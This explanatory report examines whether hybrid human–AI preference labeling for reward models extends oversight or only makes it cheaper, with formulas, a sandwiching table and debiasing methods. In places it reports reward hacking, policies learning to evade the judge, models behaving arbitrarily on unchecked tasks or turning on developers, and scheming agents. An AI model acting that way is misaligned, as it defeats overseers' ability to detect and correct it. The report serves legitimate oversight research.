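# Does hybrid human–AI labeling extend oversight, or only make it cheaper?

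## What hybrid labeling is, and what it would mean to extend oversight

Hybrid labeling is a way to produce the data that developers use to teach a language model what a good answer looks like. A second language model, the AI judge, supplies most of the verdicts, people supply a small number, and the developer combines both into one training signal. The obvious reason to do this is cost, since a human verdict can cost ten times as much as a machine's. Some researchers also hope that AI judges will let people supervise AI systems on work that those people could not reliably check by themselves. Whether hybrid labeling achieves any of this or only makes ordinary supervision cheaper is still disputed.

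### From preference labels to a trained model

A preference label records which of two model responses to a prompt is better. For example, a labeler might read a long Reddit post and two summaries of it, then pick the better summary. Developers collect tens of thousands of these labels and use them to train a reward model, which is usually a language model modified to output a single number as its score for a response.

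The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, ties the scores to the labels. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a labeler picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

If two responses have scores of 3 and 2, the difference is 1, and the predicted probability that the labeler picks the first is about 0.73. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, by minimizing the negative logarithm of each label's probability. This loss is 0.31 for a label favoring the first response and 1.31 for a label favoring the second, and a label favoring the second pulls the two scores together. Over many similar pairs, the gap settles where the predicted probability matches the share of labels favoring the first kind of response. If that share is 73 in 100, the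 gap ends up near 1.

This procedure works the same way whoever did the labeling, and whether or not they were right. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes using AI labels as replacing the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ with the probability that an AI judge does. Suppose that people prefer a short correct answer to a long wrong one 73 times in 100, and that an AI judge biased toward length picks the long one equally often. Training on the human labels then produces a gap of about +1 in favor of the correct answer, while training on the AI judge's labels runs just as smoothly and produces a gap of about −1.

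Developers next use the reward model to train the policy, the model they want to improve. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) maximize a typical objective, $(1-\beta)\,r - \beta\,D_{KL}$, where $r$ is the reward model's score, $D_{KL}$ measures how far the policy has drifted from its starting point, and $\beta$ (0.05 in their runs) sets how heavily drift is penalized. The penalty is meant to limit reward hacking, in which a policy that is optimized hard enough produces text that scores well but reads badly. It doesn't prevent this entirely. Lee and colleagues' policies often ended summaries with stray periods and spaces, which the researchers suspected were reward hacking and removed before showing the summaries to human raters.

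Reward models also help select training data and rank a language model's candidate answers when it is in use, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025). A mistake in the reward model can therefore affect the finished product in more than one way.

### Three ways to combine people and AI judges

The simplest method is pooling, which means training on all the labels together. In the example above, with 90 AI labels to every 10 human ones, about 32 labels in 100 favor the correct answer, and the gap moves from −1 to roughly −0.8. The reward model still scores the long wrong answer higher. When the AI judge errs in a consistent direction and the human set (the small human-labeled part of the data) is a tenth of the total, the human labels are too few to outweigh the AI judge's errors.

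In debiasing, the AI judge labels the same pairs that people labeled, and the developer uses the disagreements to estimate the judge's systematic error. The developer then subtracts that error from the training signal of the large AI-labeled set. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) develops this method for direct preference optimization, which trains the policy directly on preference labels without a separate reward model. *DeDPO* (2026) applies a related correction to image generators and reports results that match or exceed those from fully human labels.

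With routing, the developer decides case by case whether a person or the AI judge supplies the label. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) accept the AI judge's rating when its confidence is above a threshold and send the rest to people. This beat either source alone on their fact-checking task. *RLTHF* (2025) uses routing in reward-model training. After a language model labels every example, the developers train a reward model on those labels and use the pattern of its scores to find clusters of examples that are probably mislabeled. People review only those clusters. The developers then keep the clusters that appear to be labeled correctly, add the human corrections and train again. *RLTHF* claims to match the quality of full human annotation with a fraction of the human effort.

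In all three methods, people and AI judges can work separately. Giving a human labeler an AI assistant is a different approach, although real pipelines often do both.

### From Constitutional AI to current pipelines

The mixture of human and AI labels dates from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), in which Anthropic researchers trained an assistant without any human labels for harmfulness. They gave an AI judge a conversation, two responses and one of 16 written principles, formatted as a multiple-choice question, and used its probabilities for the two options as the label. They mixed 182,831 of these AI comparisons for harmlessness with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness to train a reward model, which they called a hybrid. Crowdworkers found the trained assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human labels. With too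 much training, though, it became preachy and padded its answers with stock reassurance.

This was pooling with a division of labor. People judged one quality and the AI judged harmlessness, so the pooled data had no human harmlessness labels that could contradict the AI's.

Lee and colleagues at Google set out to isolate the effect of replacing human labels with AI labels, which Bai and colleagues had not done. They trained otherwise similar policies on each kind of label and had people compare each policy with a baseline that had no preference training. For summaries, people preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the baseline 71% of the time and the one trained on human labels 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. For harmlessness, raters judged each response separately and rated 88% of responses harmless from the policy trained on AI labels, compared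 with 76% from the one trained on human labels. The researchers estimated that an AI label cost about $0.06 and a human label $0.67.

That is strong evidence of a saving, at least on those tasks. It can't be evidence of much else, because ordinary raters did the grading. Where such raters are reliably wrong, their error would have counted as the right answer.

Current pipelines are more complex. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one that started with 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million. In the first stage, people produced "gold" labels and several language models produced "silver" ones. The developers trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold. Where it was wrong or unsure, they retrieved similar pairs from the unlabeled pool. They retrieved eight for each gold pair it got wrong, and fewer as its confidence in the right answer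 rose (three at a confidence of 0.73). The language models then labeled these new pairs, using similar gold examples for reference. After eight rounds, a second stage sorted the remaining tens of millions of pairs with no people involved.

This doesn't fit neatly into any of the three patterns. In the first stage, the human labels served mostly as a standard and as worked examples, while the AI judges did most of the labeling. The human labels seem to have mattered a great deal. In a test on the first round only, filtering by AI judges alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which may be noise, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Liu and colleagues say that weak AI judges might explain part of the difference.

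In a second test, annotators added 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two responses, and 3.2 points when they also had search engines, code execution and AI assistants, with a strict protocol for using them. Much of the value of this human set therefore came from people with good tools, some of which were language models.

### Two things that "scaling" can mean

Researchers call the general problem "scalable oversight", but the phrase is ambiguous. Jain and colleagues note in a footnote that it may refer to spreading oversight across many inputs, so they prefer "amplified oversight" for supervising systems that surpass people.

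Suppose a company has ten million chat logs but money for only ten thousand human labels. Its labelers could judge any one of the logs well, so each log is a checkable case, meaning that the available labelers are reliably right about it in the time they have. Now suppose another company's model writes proofs that none of its labelers can follow. These proofs are hard cases, meaning that the labelers are not reliably right about them, and hiring more labelers with the same skills would not change that. Whether a case is checkable or hard depends on the labelers and the time they have, so the same proof may be checkable for a mathematician with a free week.

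Much of the literature doesn't separate extending oversight from making it cheaper. Bai and colleagues gave both reasons for what they called "scaling supervision". AI supervision may be more efficient than collecting human feedback, and AI systems already exceed people at some tasks, so somebody has to oversee them. They hoped AI supervision could meet the second need, provided that the supervisor becomes more capable along with the system it supervises and stays aligned with human intentions. The terms used to describe routing can also blur the distinction. The "hard-to-annotate" examples in *RLTHF* are hard for the language model, but the method works because the people who receive them know the answers, which makes the examples checkable in the sense used here.

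### A test that separates a saving from an extension

Testing whether hybrid labeling extends oversight or only makes it cheaper requires comparing three reward models on hard cases with known ground truth, meaning labels that are correct regardless of what people or AI judges say. The first model is trained on hybrid labels, the second on unlimited labels from the same people who made the human set, and the third on AI labels alone. If the first model matches the second for less money, hybrid labeling makes oversight cheaper. If the first model beats both of the others, hybrid labeling extends oversight. This test was devised for this report, and none of the papers named so far proposes it.

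The second model needs unlimited human labels because adding labels is enough to correct some human error. Random mistakes average out when enough people label, so a hybrid that beats a thousand human labels might only match what a hundred thousand would have achieved. To extend oversight, a hybrid would have to overcome errors that most labelers share, which more human labels don't correct. Since no one can collect unlimited labels, in practice an experimenter would have to add human labels until performance stops improving.

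Comparing the hybrid with the AI-only model guards against the opposite mistake, which is crediting the combination with a gain that came from the AI alone. An AI judge may already be better than the labelers, as the harmlessness result of Lee and colleagues suggests can happen. Suppose the human-labeled reward model is right on 60 of 100 hard cases and the AI-labeled one on 70. A hybrid that scores 70 beats the human-labeled model, but the human labels contributed nothing to that gain. A hybrid that scores 65 is worse than using the AI labels alone. Only a hybrid that scores above 70 has achieved something that neither source could have achieved alone.

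Lee and colleagues ran something close to these three arms on summarization. The policy trained on pooled human and AI labels beat the baseline 71% of the time. Human labels alone reached 74% in the same experiment, and AI labels alone reached 71% in the main one, so the pooled policy did no better than either. But these win rates measure raters' preferences about Reddit summaries, which are not ground truth on hard cases, and the researchers suggested that a mix with far more AI labels than human ones might do better.

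### Sandwiching

The test requires someone who knows the right answer when the labelers don't, which raises the question of why that person isn't doing the labeling. Sandwiching, an experimental design that the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, uses such people only to grade the results. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts grade it at the end. The non-experts are then in roughly the position everyone would be in with a system more capable than all human experts, except that someone can catch their mistakes.

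*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports a first, simplified version. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant that they knew to be unreliable. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions, and from QuALITY, which tests comprehension of stories of about 5,000 words. For QuALITY, participants had five minutes, which was too little time to read the story. Existing answer keys replaced the experts.

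| Who answered | MMLU (% correct) | QuALITY (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| One person, unaided | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Four people, unaided, weighted vote | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One person with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The second row shows the effect of extra labels from the same people. A vote among four participants added almost nine points on MMLU, where each presumably knew different things. It added 1.4 points on QuALITY, because nobody had time to read the story and there was little knowledge to pool.

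The assisted participants beat both the unaided people and the model, which looks like an extension of oversight. But the result comes from a 2022 assistant and concerns people in conversation with a model. Bowman and colleagues did not train a reward model on the answers. They also showed participants the correct answer after each question, which no one could do in real use, and excluded one participant in each group for performing too well unaided. On the MMLU questions where the assisted participants' group vote reached maximum confidence, only 81% of the answers were correct.

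Sandwiching also needs a task that some expert can grade. A hybrid method that lets laypeople answer medical questions as well as doctors do has passed a real test, but applying that result to questions no doctor can answer requires assuming that the method fails no more often on them.

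## The two positions and the points on which they part

People on both sides of this dispute worry that AI systems are taking on harder work while people get no better at checking it. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike (2023), then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, graphed task difficulty against AI progress. As AI progresses, it can do harder tasks, but the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate stays about the same. Leike expected reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual training procedure in which people supply the labels, to start failing once AI systems moved past that level. His example was a language model that writes an entire code base. The code might contain many subtle bugs, and people are already bad at finding bugs.

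Hybrid labeling adds an AI judge to a set of human labels. On one view, the human labels set the standard, and the judge applies it to cases that people couldn't label themselves. On the other, people can correct the judge only on cases they can already judge themselves, and its errors on harder cases enter the reward model undetected.

### The argument that it extends oversight

The following argument is reconstructed from Leike's talks and writing and from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on Google DeepMind's approach to safety. No single author makes the argument in full.

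1. People only need to convey the standard for a good response, and a modest number of labels can do that.
2. A capable AI judge can apply the standard to cases that people lack the knowledge or time to judge.
3. People and AI judges err on different cases, so each can catch some of the other's mistakes.
4. AI labels are cheap, which frees people for the cases that need them most.
5. A reward model trained on hybrid labels can therefore be right on hard cases where neither source alone would have been enough.

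The argument starts from the difference between knowing what you want and checking whether you got it. Leike said the ambition was for machines to do all the cognitive labor of evaluation, so that people could concentrate on expressing their preferences. Shah and colleagues give the example of a legal contract several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to confirm that it does what the client wanted, so labeling one contract would be prohibitively expensive. But a second AI system could point to a flaw in a few lines, and a person could quickly judge whether those lines defeat the client's purpose.

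In that example, a person still gives the verdict, but in hybrid labeling the AI judge also decides, in most cases, whether the flaw matters. It bases this decision on what it has learned about people's purposes from a small number of their verdicts. Shah and colleagues allow for this, writing that AI can imitate or take over some aspects of human judgment, depending on how much people have come to trust it.

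In a later talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) described an extreme version of relying on few labels. In "RLHF YOLO", as he called it, developers collect a batch of human feedback and hope for the best. He said it might work if the model thoroughly understood human values from those few preferences. He had been skeptical, but he wanted to see the experiment.

Leike had described a more careful version in the December 2023 post *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. Developers would train a large model on questions that people can answer, so that it learns to generalize the concept "truth" to questions that people can't. The human answers could even be less accurate than the model's own. This is a form of weak-to-strong training, in which a more capable model learns from a less capable teacher's labels in the hope that it surpasses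 the teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) studied the idea using a weaker model in place of the human teacher.

The labels in this scheme elicit knowledge the model already has. Suppose a model has absorbed most of the medical literature. A few thousand labels on simple medical questions would add almost nothing to that knowledge, but they might teach the model to give the true answer rather than the most reassuring one. If it learns that distinction, it can apply it to a question about a drug interaction that none of the labelers has heard of.

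One of the combinations in Leike's post is close to a modern hybrid pipeline. People label preferences with AI assistance, and developers train their most powerful model on those labels as a reward model. But Leike was not fully convinced. He wrote that using such a model on tasks nobody can evaluate involves a "leap of faith on generalization", and that he was "not a fan" of taking it. He expected that superhuman models would recognize when developers were taking the leap, and that this would be a natural moment for a model to turn on them. He also noted that his team hadn't yet studied how well such a reward model holds up when another model is optimized against it. He is more hopeful in a later post, *Alignment is not solved* (2026), and writes in its subtitle that alignment "increasingly looks solvable", but that is a view of the whole field, not an endorsement of hybrid labels.

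Researchers who work on hybrid methods more directly support the claim that people and AI err on different cases. Shah and colleagues present "hybridisation", their term for combining labels from people and AI, as a way to use complementary strengths. They discuss it under amplified oversight, where their standard is feedback as good as a person would give if they understood all of the AI's reasons for an output and could reflect without limit. They don't say that hybridisation meets that standard.

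Jain and colleagues give two reasons to expect people to keep contributing even when AI judges are better overall. First, a policy that has learned to exploit the weaknesses of one kind of judge may be less able to exploit both kinds. Second, human preferences define a "slice" of the data on which people are more accurate by definition. The second reason covers fewer cases than it seems to. A person's preference between two poems may settle which is better for that person, but a preference between two drug trial designs depends on what each trial would do to the patients, and the person can be wrong about that. In most hard cases, people have authority over the values involved but can still be wrong about the facts.

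Shah and colleagues argue that expensive oversight will probably prevent harm in the average case but may miss rare failures. An AI system might behave badly only in a few unusual contexts, and cheap AI judges can examine vastly more inputs than people can. But if any competent labeler would have recognized the rare failure on seeing it, using an AI judge to find it only saved labor.

The time people save could still help with hard cases. Suppose a company has 10,000 cases and pays for five minutes of human attention on each. If an AI judge handles 9,900 of them, the same budget covers more than eight hours on each of the remaining 100. Many cases that are too hard to check in five minutes can be checked in a working day. By a strict standard this is also a saving, because a company with unlimited money could have paid for a day on every case, but it changes what a company with a limited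 budget can check.

### The argument that it only makes oversight cheaper

The opposing argument is a reconstruction too. It draws mainly on *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute. The paper is about AI agents that carry out alignment research, including research on whether the next generation of agents is safe to deploy. It doesn't discuss hybrid preference labels, but much of its reasoning applies to them.

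1. People can reliably label only checkable cases, so the trustworthy part of the human set contains no hard ones.
2. Agreement between people and the AI judge on checkable cases is no evidence that the judge is right on hard ones.
3. The judge's errors on hard cases therefore go uncorrected and become targets for the reward model, and then for the policy.
4. A validation set labeled by the same people can't show these errors.
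5. Hybrid labeling therefore supplies the oversight that people could already provide, at a lower price, and leaves the hard cases to the AI judge alone.

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, which don't. A fuzzy task can still be easy to supervise. For example, anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even though nobody can fully specify what makes that true. But on what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, human judgment is systematically flawed. Human approval of an answer then doesn't indicate that it is correct, so training directly on human feedback isn't enough.

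One possible solution is to train on an easier task and rely on generalization. Bowkis and colleagues call the easier task a training proxy and the intended one the true task. For example, developers might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will then be good at designing experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. But nobody can directly measure whether the skill has transferred unless they can evaluate the true task. In hybrid labeling, the checkable cases serve as the proxy and the hard cases are the true task.

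A little arithmetic shows how much this can leave unknown. If $w$ is the share of cases that are checkable, and $a_c$ and $a_h$ are the AI judge's accuracy on checkable and hard cases, its overall accuracy is

$$A = w\,a_c + (1-w)\,a_h$$

The human set gives an estimate of $a_c$. If that estimate is 95% and 90% of cases are checkable, overall accuracy could be anywhere from 85.5% to 95.5%, depending on $a_h$, which is unknown. If only half of the cases are checkable, the range is 47.5% to 97.5%. More human labels would make the estimate of $a_c$ more precise but would not narrow either range. If Leike's graph is right, $w$, the checkable share, falls as AI systems take on harder work.

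The claim that agreement on checkable cases is "no evidence" is too strong if taken literally. To check a long proof, anyone would choose a judge that gets 95% of short proofs right over one that gets 60%. But the human-labeled set alone can't show how much of that advantage remains on long proofs. A judge that follows the logic and a judge that accepts any professional-looking proof might agree with people equally often on short proofs but give different verdicts on long ones.

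Asking people to label some hard cases for validation can make matters worse. Suppose labelers are right on 60% of hard pairs and an AI judge is right on 80%, with independent errors. The judge will agree with the labelers only 56% of the time (48% when both are right and 8% when both are wrong). A second judge that has learned to copy all the labelers' mistakes will agree with them every time, but be right on only 60% of the pairs. A developer who used this validation set to choose between the judges would pick the less accurate one and think it was always right.

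Bowkis and colleagues also consider a second solution, breaking a difficult judgment into parts that people can check. Leike proposed something similar in 2023. In his scheme, people evaluate first-level tasks unaided, second-level tasks with an assistant trained on first-level tasks, and so on. A reviewer who can't find the bugs in a code base may easily confirm one after an assistant points to the line and to an input that triggers it. Leike held that evaluating something is generally easier than producing it, though he allowed for exceptions such as some problems in cryptography.

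Bowkis and colleagues reply that some of the parts will still need difficult judgment. For example, to find out whether a new AI agent is scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal), people might have to judge how relevant an experiment on a different, specially trained model is to the new agent. Experts can disagree about that, and if they misjudge it, any conclusion that relies on the experiment may be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues still think decomposition is useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they say it is an open question whether this holds for the tasks that matter in alignment research.

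Recombining the parts creates another difficulty, because their errors may be correlated. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each suggest that an AI agent is safe. Together they make a strong case if they are independent, but they may provide little more evidence than one paper if they all depend on the same mistaken assumption. The same applies to pipelines that take a vote among several AI judges. Ten judges that each err on 10% of cases will almost never all be wrong together if their errors are independent. But if they share a blind spot, a kind of case on which an AI judge is systematically wrong without signalling doubt, they could all be wrong on the same 10%, with no disagreement to reveal the errors.

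Leike had already acknowledged part of this problem. He said that at higher levels the assistant has to do work that people can't evaluate directly, and it is hard to know when to trust the assistant. He added that the system might learn to recognize tasks above the highest level anyone checks and behave arbitrarily on them.

### People fail on hard cases too

Someone who favors hybrid labeling could object that this standard is impossible to meet. If a reward model trained on unlimited human labels would also misjudge long proofs, it seems unfair to fault hybrid labeling for the same failure.

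The objection is correct about what to compare, so the three-way test described earlier compares the hybrid with unlimited human labels. But under that test, finding that a hybrid is no worse than people on hard cases shows only that it makes oversight cheaper.

The objection is stronger against a different claim, that hybrid labels are worse than human labels on hard cases. The argument that hybrid labeling only makes oversight cheaper doesn't need this claim, but Bowkis and colleagues defend something like it for research. They concede that human research contains undetected errors too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light waves, and gave it up only after experiments and a new theory. Physics could recover because its hypotheses were relatively easy and safe to test. But an overoptimistic safety assessment might lead people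 to deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues also give reasons to expect AI errors to be harder to catch than human ones. Training for human approval leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice. AI agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. In one of their examples, an agent names a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents with the same weights and training data may repeat each other's errors. Agents can also produce more work than reviewers have time to read, and some of their arguments may be too difficult for any human to follow. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that AI research that has passed human review could contain more errors than equivalent human research.

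Some of these reasons apply fully to preference labels. A single AI judge may label millions of pairs and repeat the same error throughout, whereas human labelers differ from one another. A bare preference label also contains no reasoning, so it gives a reviewer less to inspect than a research paper does. But human labelers share biases too. Shah and colleagues suggest that tired or unmotivated raters may fall back on preferring longer answers, a pattern that the reward model then learns and the policy exploits. Which kind of label is worse on hard cases probably depends on the task.

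A flawed AI judge may still be more accurate than the human labelers on hard cases. If it is, a developer should prefer its labels, but finding out whether it is more accurate is the harder problem.

### The conditional view

An intermediate view is that hybrid labeling can extend oversight, but only if one of two conditions is met. Either people and the AI judge make mistakes on different cases and there is some sign of which to believe, or there is an independent check on the answer.

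Jain and colleagues, who study human–AI teams, state the condition about errors most precisely. They point out that routing can improve on the AI judge only if people are better than the judge on the cases they receive. They attribute their success on fact-checking to the AI judge's fairly well calibrated confidence and to human accuracy falling less than the judge's on the cases where the judge was unsure.

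Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, turn the idea into a formula. Let $H=1$ when the human answer is right and $A=1$ when the AI's is, with 0 for wrong answers. They define the opportunity $\Omega$ and the risk $R$ as

$$\Omega = \Pr(H=1, A=0), \qquad R = \Pr(H=0, A=1)$$

The opportunity, $\Omega$, is the share of cases in which the human answer would correct an AI error, and the risk, $R$, is the share in which it would replace a correct AI answer with a wrong one. A perfect router, which picks the right answer whenever either source has it, is more accurate than the AI by $\Omega$ and more accurate than people by $R$, so its gain over the better of the two is the smaller of $\Omega$ and $R$.

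The table gives two invented sets of 100 hard cases. In both, people are right on 60 and the AI judge on 70, but the overlap between their errors differs.

| | Errors differ | AI errors are also human errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 45 | 60 |
| Only people right | 15 | 0 |
| Only the AI judge right | 25 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 30 |
| Perfect router right | 85 | 70 |

A perfect router gains 15 points over the AI judge when people and the judge make different errors, but it gains nothing when people are also wrong on every case that the judge gets wrong. A developer can't tell from the accuracy figures alone which situation applies.

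Differing errors help only if there is a way to tell who is right. If a developer in the first situation settled the 40 disagreements by tossing a coin, about 65 answers would be right, which is worse than using the AI judge alone. Shi and colleagues found large potential gains on safety-related tasks but could rarely achieve them with the methods they tried.

A router can only choose between the human's answer and the AI's, so it fails whenever both are wrong. A reward model trained on the combined labels could in principle get around this limit by learning a rule that gives the right answer even in those cases. Weak-to-strong training aims for this result, which depends on how well the model generalizes, not on which labeler erred on which items.

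An independent check, such as running a program, gives evidence about the right answer that doesn't depend on the opinion of the labelers or the AI judge. Leike discussed several such checks in his 2024 talk, along with sandwiching, and warned that outcomes and expert labels will both eventually be unavailable. For example, carrying out an AI agent's plan to learn whether it harms people could cause that harm.

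Leike was more enthusiastic about planting flaws. A developer takes a response that nobody can fully evaluate and adds a flaw to it. The altered version is most likely worse, so the developer gets a labeled pair on a hard task without judging the original. This partly answers the complaint about validation sets, since the label doesn't depend on a human deciding which response is better. Leike cautioned that the kinds of flaws matter a lot and that natural ones are hard to make. An AI judge might find every planted flaw and still miss the ones that models produce on their own.

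Consistency can also serve as a check. In a 2023 post, Leike suggests cross-examining a model by asking the same question in different ways, among other tests. A model that passed enough of these tests would be either telling the truth or "an incredibly consistent liar". But an AI judge with an honest, stable misconception might also pass, so consistency is better evidence against lying than against blind spots.

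These conditions may become harder to verify as AI improves. Jain and colleagues expect expert labels for testing methods like theirs to become harder to collect, and suspect there may already be no good way to get them on subjects such as moral reasoning. Developers may then be relying on a difference in errors that they can no longer measure.

### Four points of disagreement

The two positions differ on four questions, and evidence can bear on each of them.

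1. What can the human set correct? If the AI judge makes the same kind of error on hard cases as on checkable ones, a correction learned from a few human labels could work on both. If its errors on hard cases are of another kind, the human set has nothing to say about them.
2. Does judgment learned on checkable cases carry over to hard ones? Leike's proposal depends on a model learning "truth" from questions that people can answer, and not "what people would say", which fits the same labels about as well. Shah and colleagues hope that AI judges will generalize from simple cases to complex ones, but think it unlikely that they will do so perfectly on arbitrary questions. They therefore want judges that can recognize their own limits and ask for help.
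3. Do people and AI judges err on different cases? Combining their labels offers little if they don't. AI judges learn from human writing and often from human labels, so there is reason to expect some overlap, and the overlap on hard cases matters most here.
4. Can people be helped to check more? Tools, time and AI assistance could turn hard cases into checkable ones, which would let the human set grow into territory that now belongs to the AI judge alone. But an assistant that persuades people to accept its own mistakes would remove the difference in errors that made them useful.

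All four points matter more when developers are training a policy. If an AI judge wrongly gives top marks to one response in 100, and a policy produces 100 candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance that at least one candidate has wrongly received top marks. Reinforcement learning can make such responses more common. When bad behavior seems to disappear during training, Shah and colleagues warn, the policy may have improved or may have learned to behave badly in ways that the judge can't detect. They recommend checking the finished policy with different techniques from those used to train it. A correction, a generalization or a difference in errors that developers measured on ordinary responses also has to hold on responses that training has selected for high scores. Reviewers working with an AI assistant have to judge those responses reliably too.

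## What a small human-labeled set can correct, and what it cannot

Debiasing has the clearest mathematics of the three ways to combine people and AI judges. Under the right conditions, subtracting the AI judge's average error from its verdicts provably recovers the answer people would have given, without asking them about every case. However, the human-labeled cases have to be like the rest, and the method doesn't correct errors in people's own judgments.

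### Correcting an average

Suppose a company wants to know what share of its chatbot's answers people would call helpful. Its AI judge rates 80% of 100,000 answers as helpful. The company also draws 1,000 more answers at random from the same chat logs and has both people and the judge rate them. In this sample, the judge rates 81% as helpful and people rate 73% as helpful, so the judge's figure is about 8 points too high. Subtracting 8 points from 80% gives an estimate of 72%.

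Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this method for scientists who have many machine predictions and few measurements. It builds on an older technique from survey sampling. If $f(X)$ is the judge's verdict on case $X$ (1 for approval, 0 for rejection) and $Y$ is the human verdict, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(Y_i - f(X_i)\bigr)$$

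The AI average comes from the $N$ cases that only the judge rated. The mean human-minus-AI difference comes from the $n$ cases in the human set. If both sets are random draws from the same population, and the developer didn't train the judge on either of them, the expected value of the estimate is

$$E[\hat\theta] = E[f(X)] + E[Y] - E[f(X)] = E[Y]$$

The judge's verdicts cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased for the human answer however good or bad the judge is. The judge makes the estimate more precise. In the example, the human labels alone would have given an estimate of 73%. The judge approved slightly more answers in the sample than in the logs as a whole, which suggests that the sample contained slightly better answers, and the formula adjusts for that.

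The variance of the estimate is $\sigma^2_{f-Y}/n + \sigma^2_f/N$, where $\sigma^2_{f-Y}$ is the variance of the judge's errors and $\sigma^2_f$ is the variance of its verdicts. If people approve half of all answers, and the judge agrees with them 92% of the time and errs equally often in each direction, the margin of error from 1,000 human labels falls from 3.1 points to 1.8.

The cancellation also does harm when people are wrong about some kind of answer and the judge is right, because the formula then treats the judge's correct verdicts as errors and subtracts them. Angelopoulos and colleagues had in mind outcomes such as protein structures, for which "gold-standard" labels come from laboratory experiments, but in hybrid labeling the gold standard is someone's opinion. Prediction-powered inference therefore estimates the result that unlimited labels from the same people would give, which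 makes it by design a way to save money.

The other limit comes from where the human-labeled cases are drawn. If the human set $H$ and the target cases $T$ are different populations, the estimate is off by

$$E_H[Y-f(X)] - E_T[Y-f(X)]$$

This is the difference between the judge's average error in the two places. If the company's raters had rated only short factual chats, where the judge was 2 points too generous, the corrected estimate would still have been 6 points too high.

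When the human-labeled set has a different mix of cases from the target, statisticians can often correct for this by giving extra weight to labeled cases of the kinds that are more common in the target. The human set must contain some cases of each kind, because reweighting cannot recover the judge's error on a kind that nobody labeled. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to certain shifts between the two sets, but *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) argues that existing estimators still lack a general, justified way to handle such differences, and proposes new estimators that have one.

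### From an average to a training signal

Training a model requires more than one average, but the same idea applies. Developers can average a training loss in place of a verdict, and estimate how much the AI labels distort that loss. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* does this in a method called Debiased DPO. Write $\hat z$ for the AI judge's label on a pair, $z$ for the human label, and $\ell(\pi, z)$ for the loss that ordinary direct preference optimization (DPO) assigns to policy $\pi$ on a pair with label $z$. The method minimizes

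$$L(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{AI set}} \ell(\pi,\hat z_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{human set}} w_i\,\bigl[\ell(\pi,\hat z_i) - \ell(\pi,z_i)\bigr]$$

The sum over the AI set is the AI-label loss, which a developer would minimize if they trusted the judge completely. The loss is low when the policy has shifted probability, relative to the starting model, toward the responses the judge preferred.

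The sum over the human set is the correction. When people and the judge agree on a pair, the two losses inside the brackets cancel, so the correction comes entirely from disagreements. For each disagreement, the method removes the loss for the judge's choice and adds the loss for the human one. Because the method averages over the small human set separately, each disagreement counts for much more than it would in a pooled dataset. With 90,000 AI labels and 1,000 human ones, each disagreement has the weight of 90 AI labels.

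A small human-labeled set can correct an AI judge's error if the error is systematic and people can see it. In the earlier example of a judge biased toward length, the reward model still scored the long wrong answer higher after the human and AI labels were pooled. Debiasing adds the 46-point difference between people and the judge to the judge's 27% support for the correct answer. This restores the human share of 73% and gives the correct answer a score lead of about 1.

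The remaining term, $w_i$, is a density ratio. It allows for human-labeled responses that came from a different model than the AI-labeled ones:

$$w = \frac{\pi_{AI}(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_{AI}(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{H}(y_1\mid x)\,\pi_{H}(y_2\mid x)}$$

The model $\pi_{AI}$ wrote the responses in the AI-labeled set, and $\pi_H$ wrote those in the human-labeled set. If $\pi_{AI}$ is twice as likely as $\pi_H$ to write each response in a pair, that pair counts four times.

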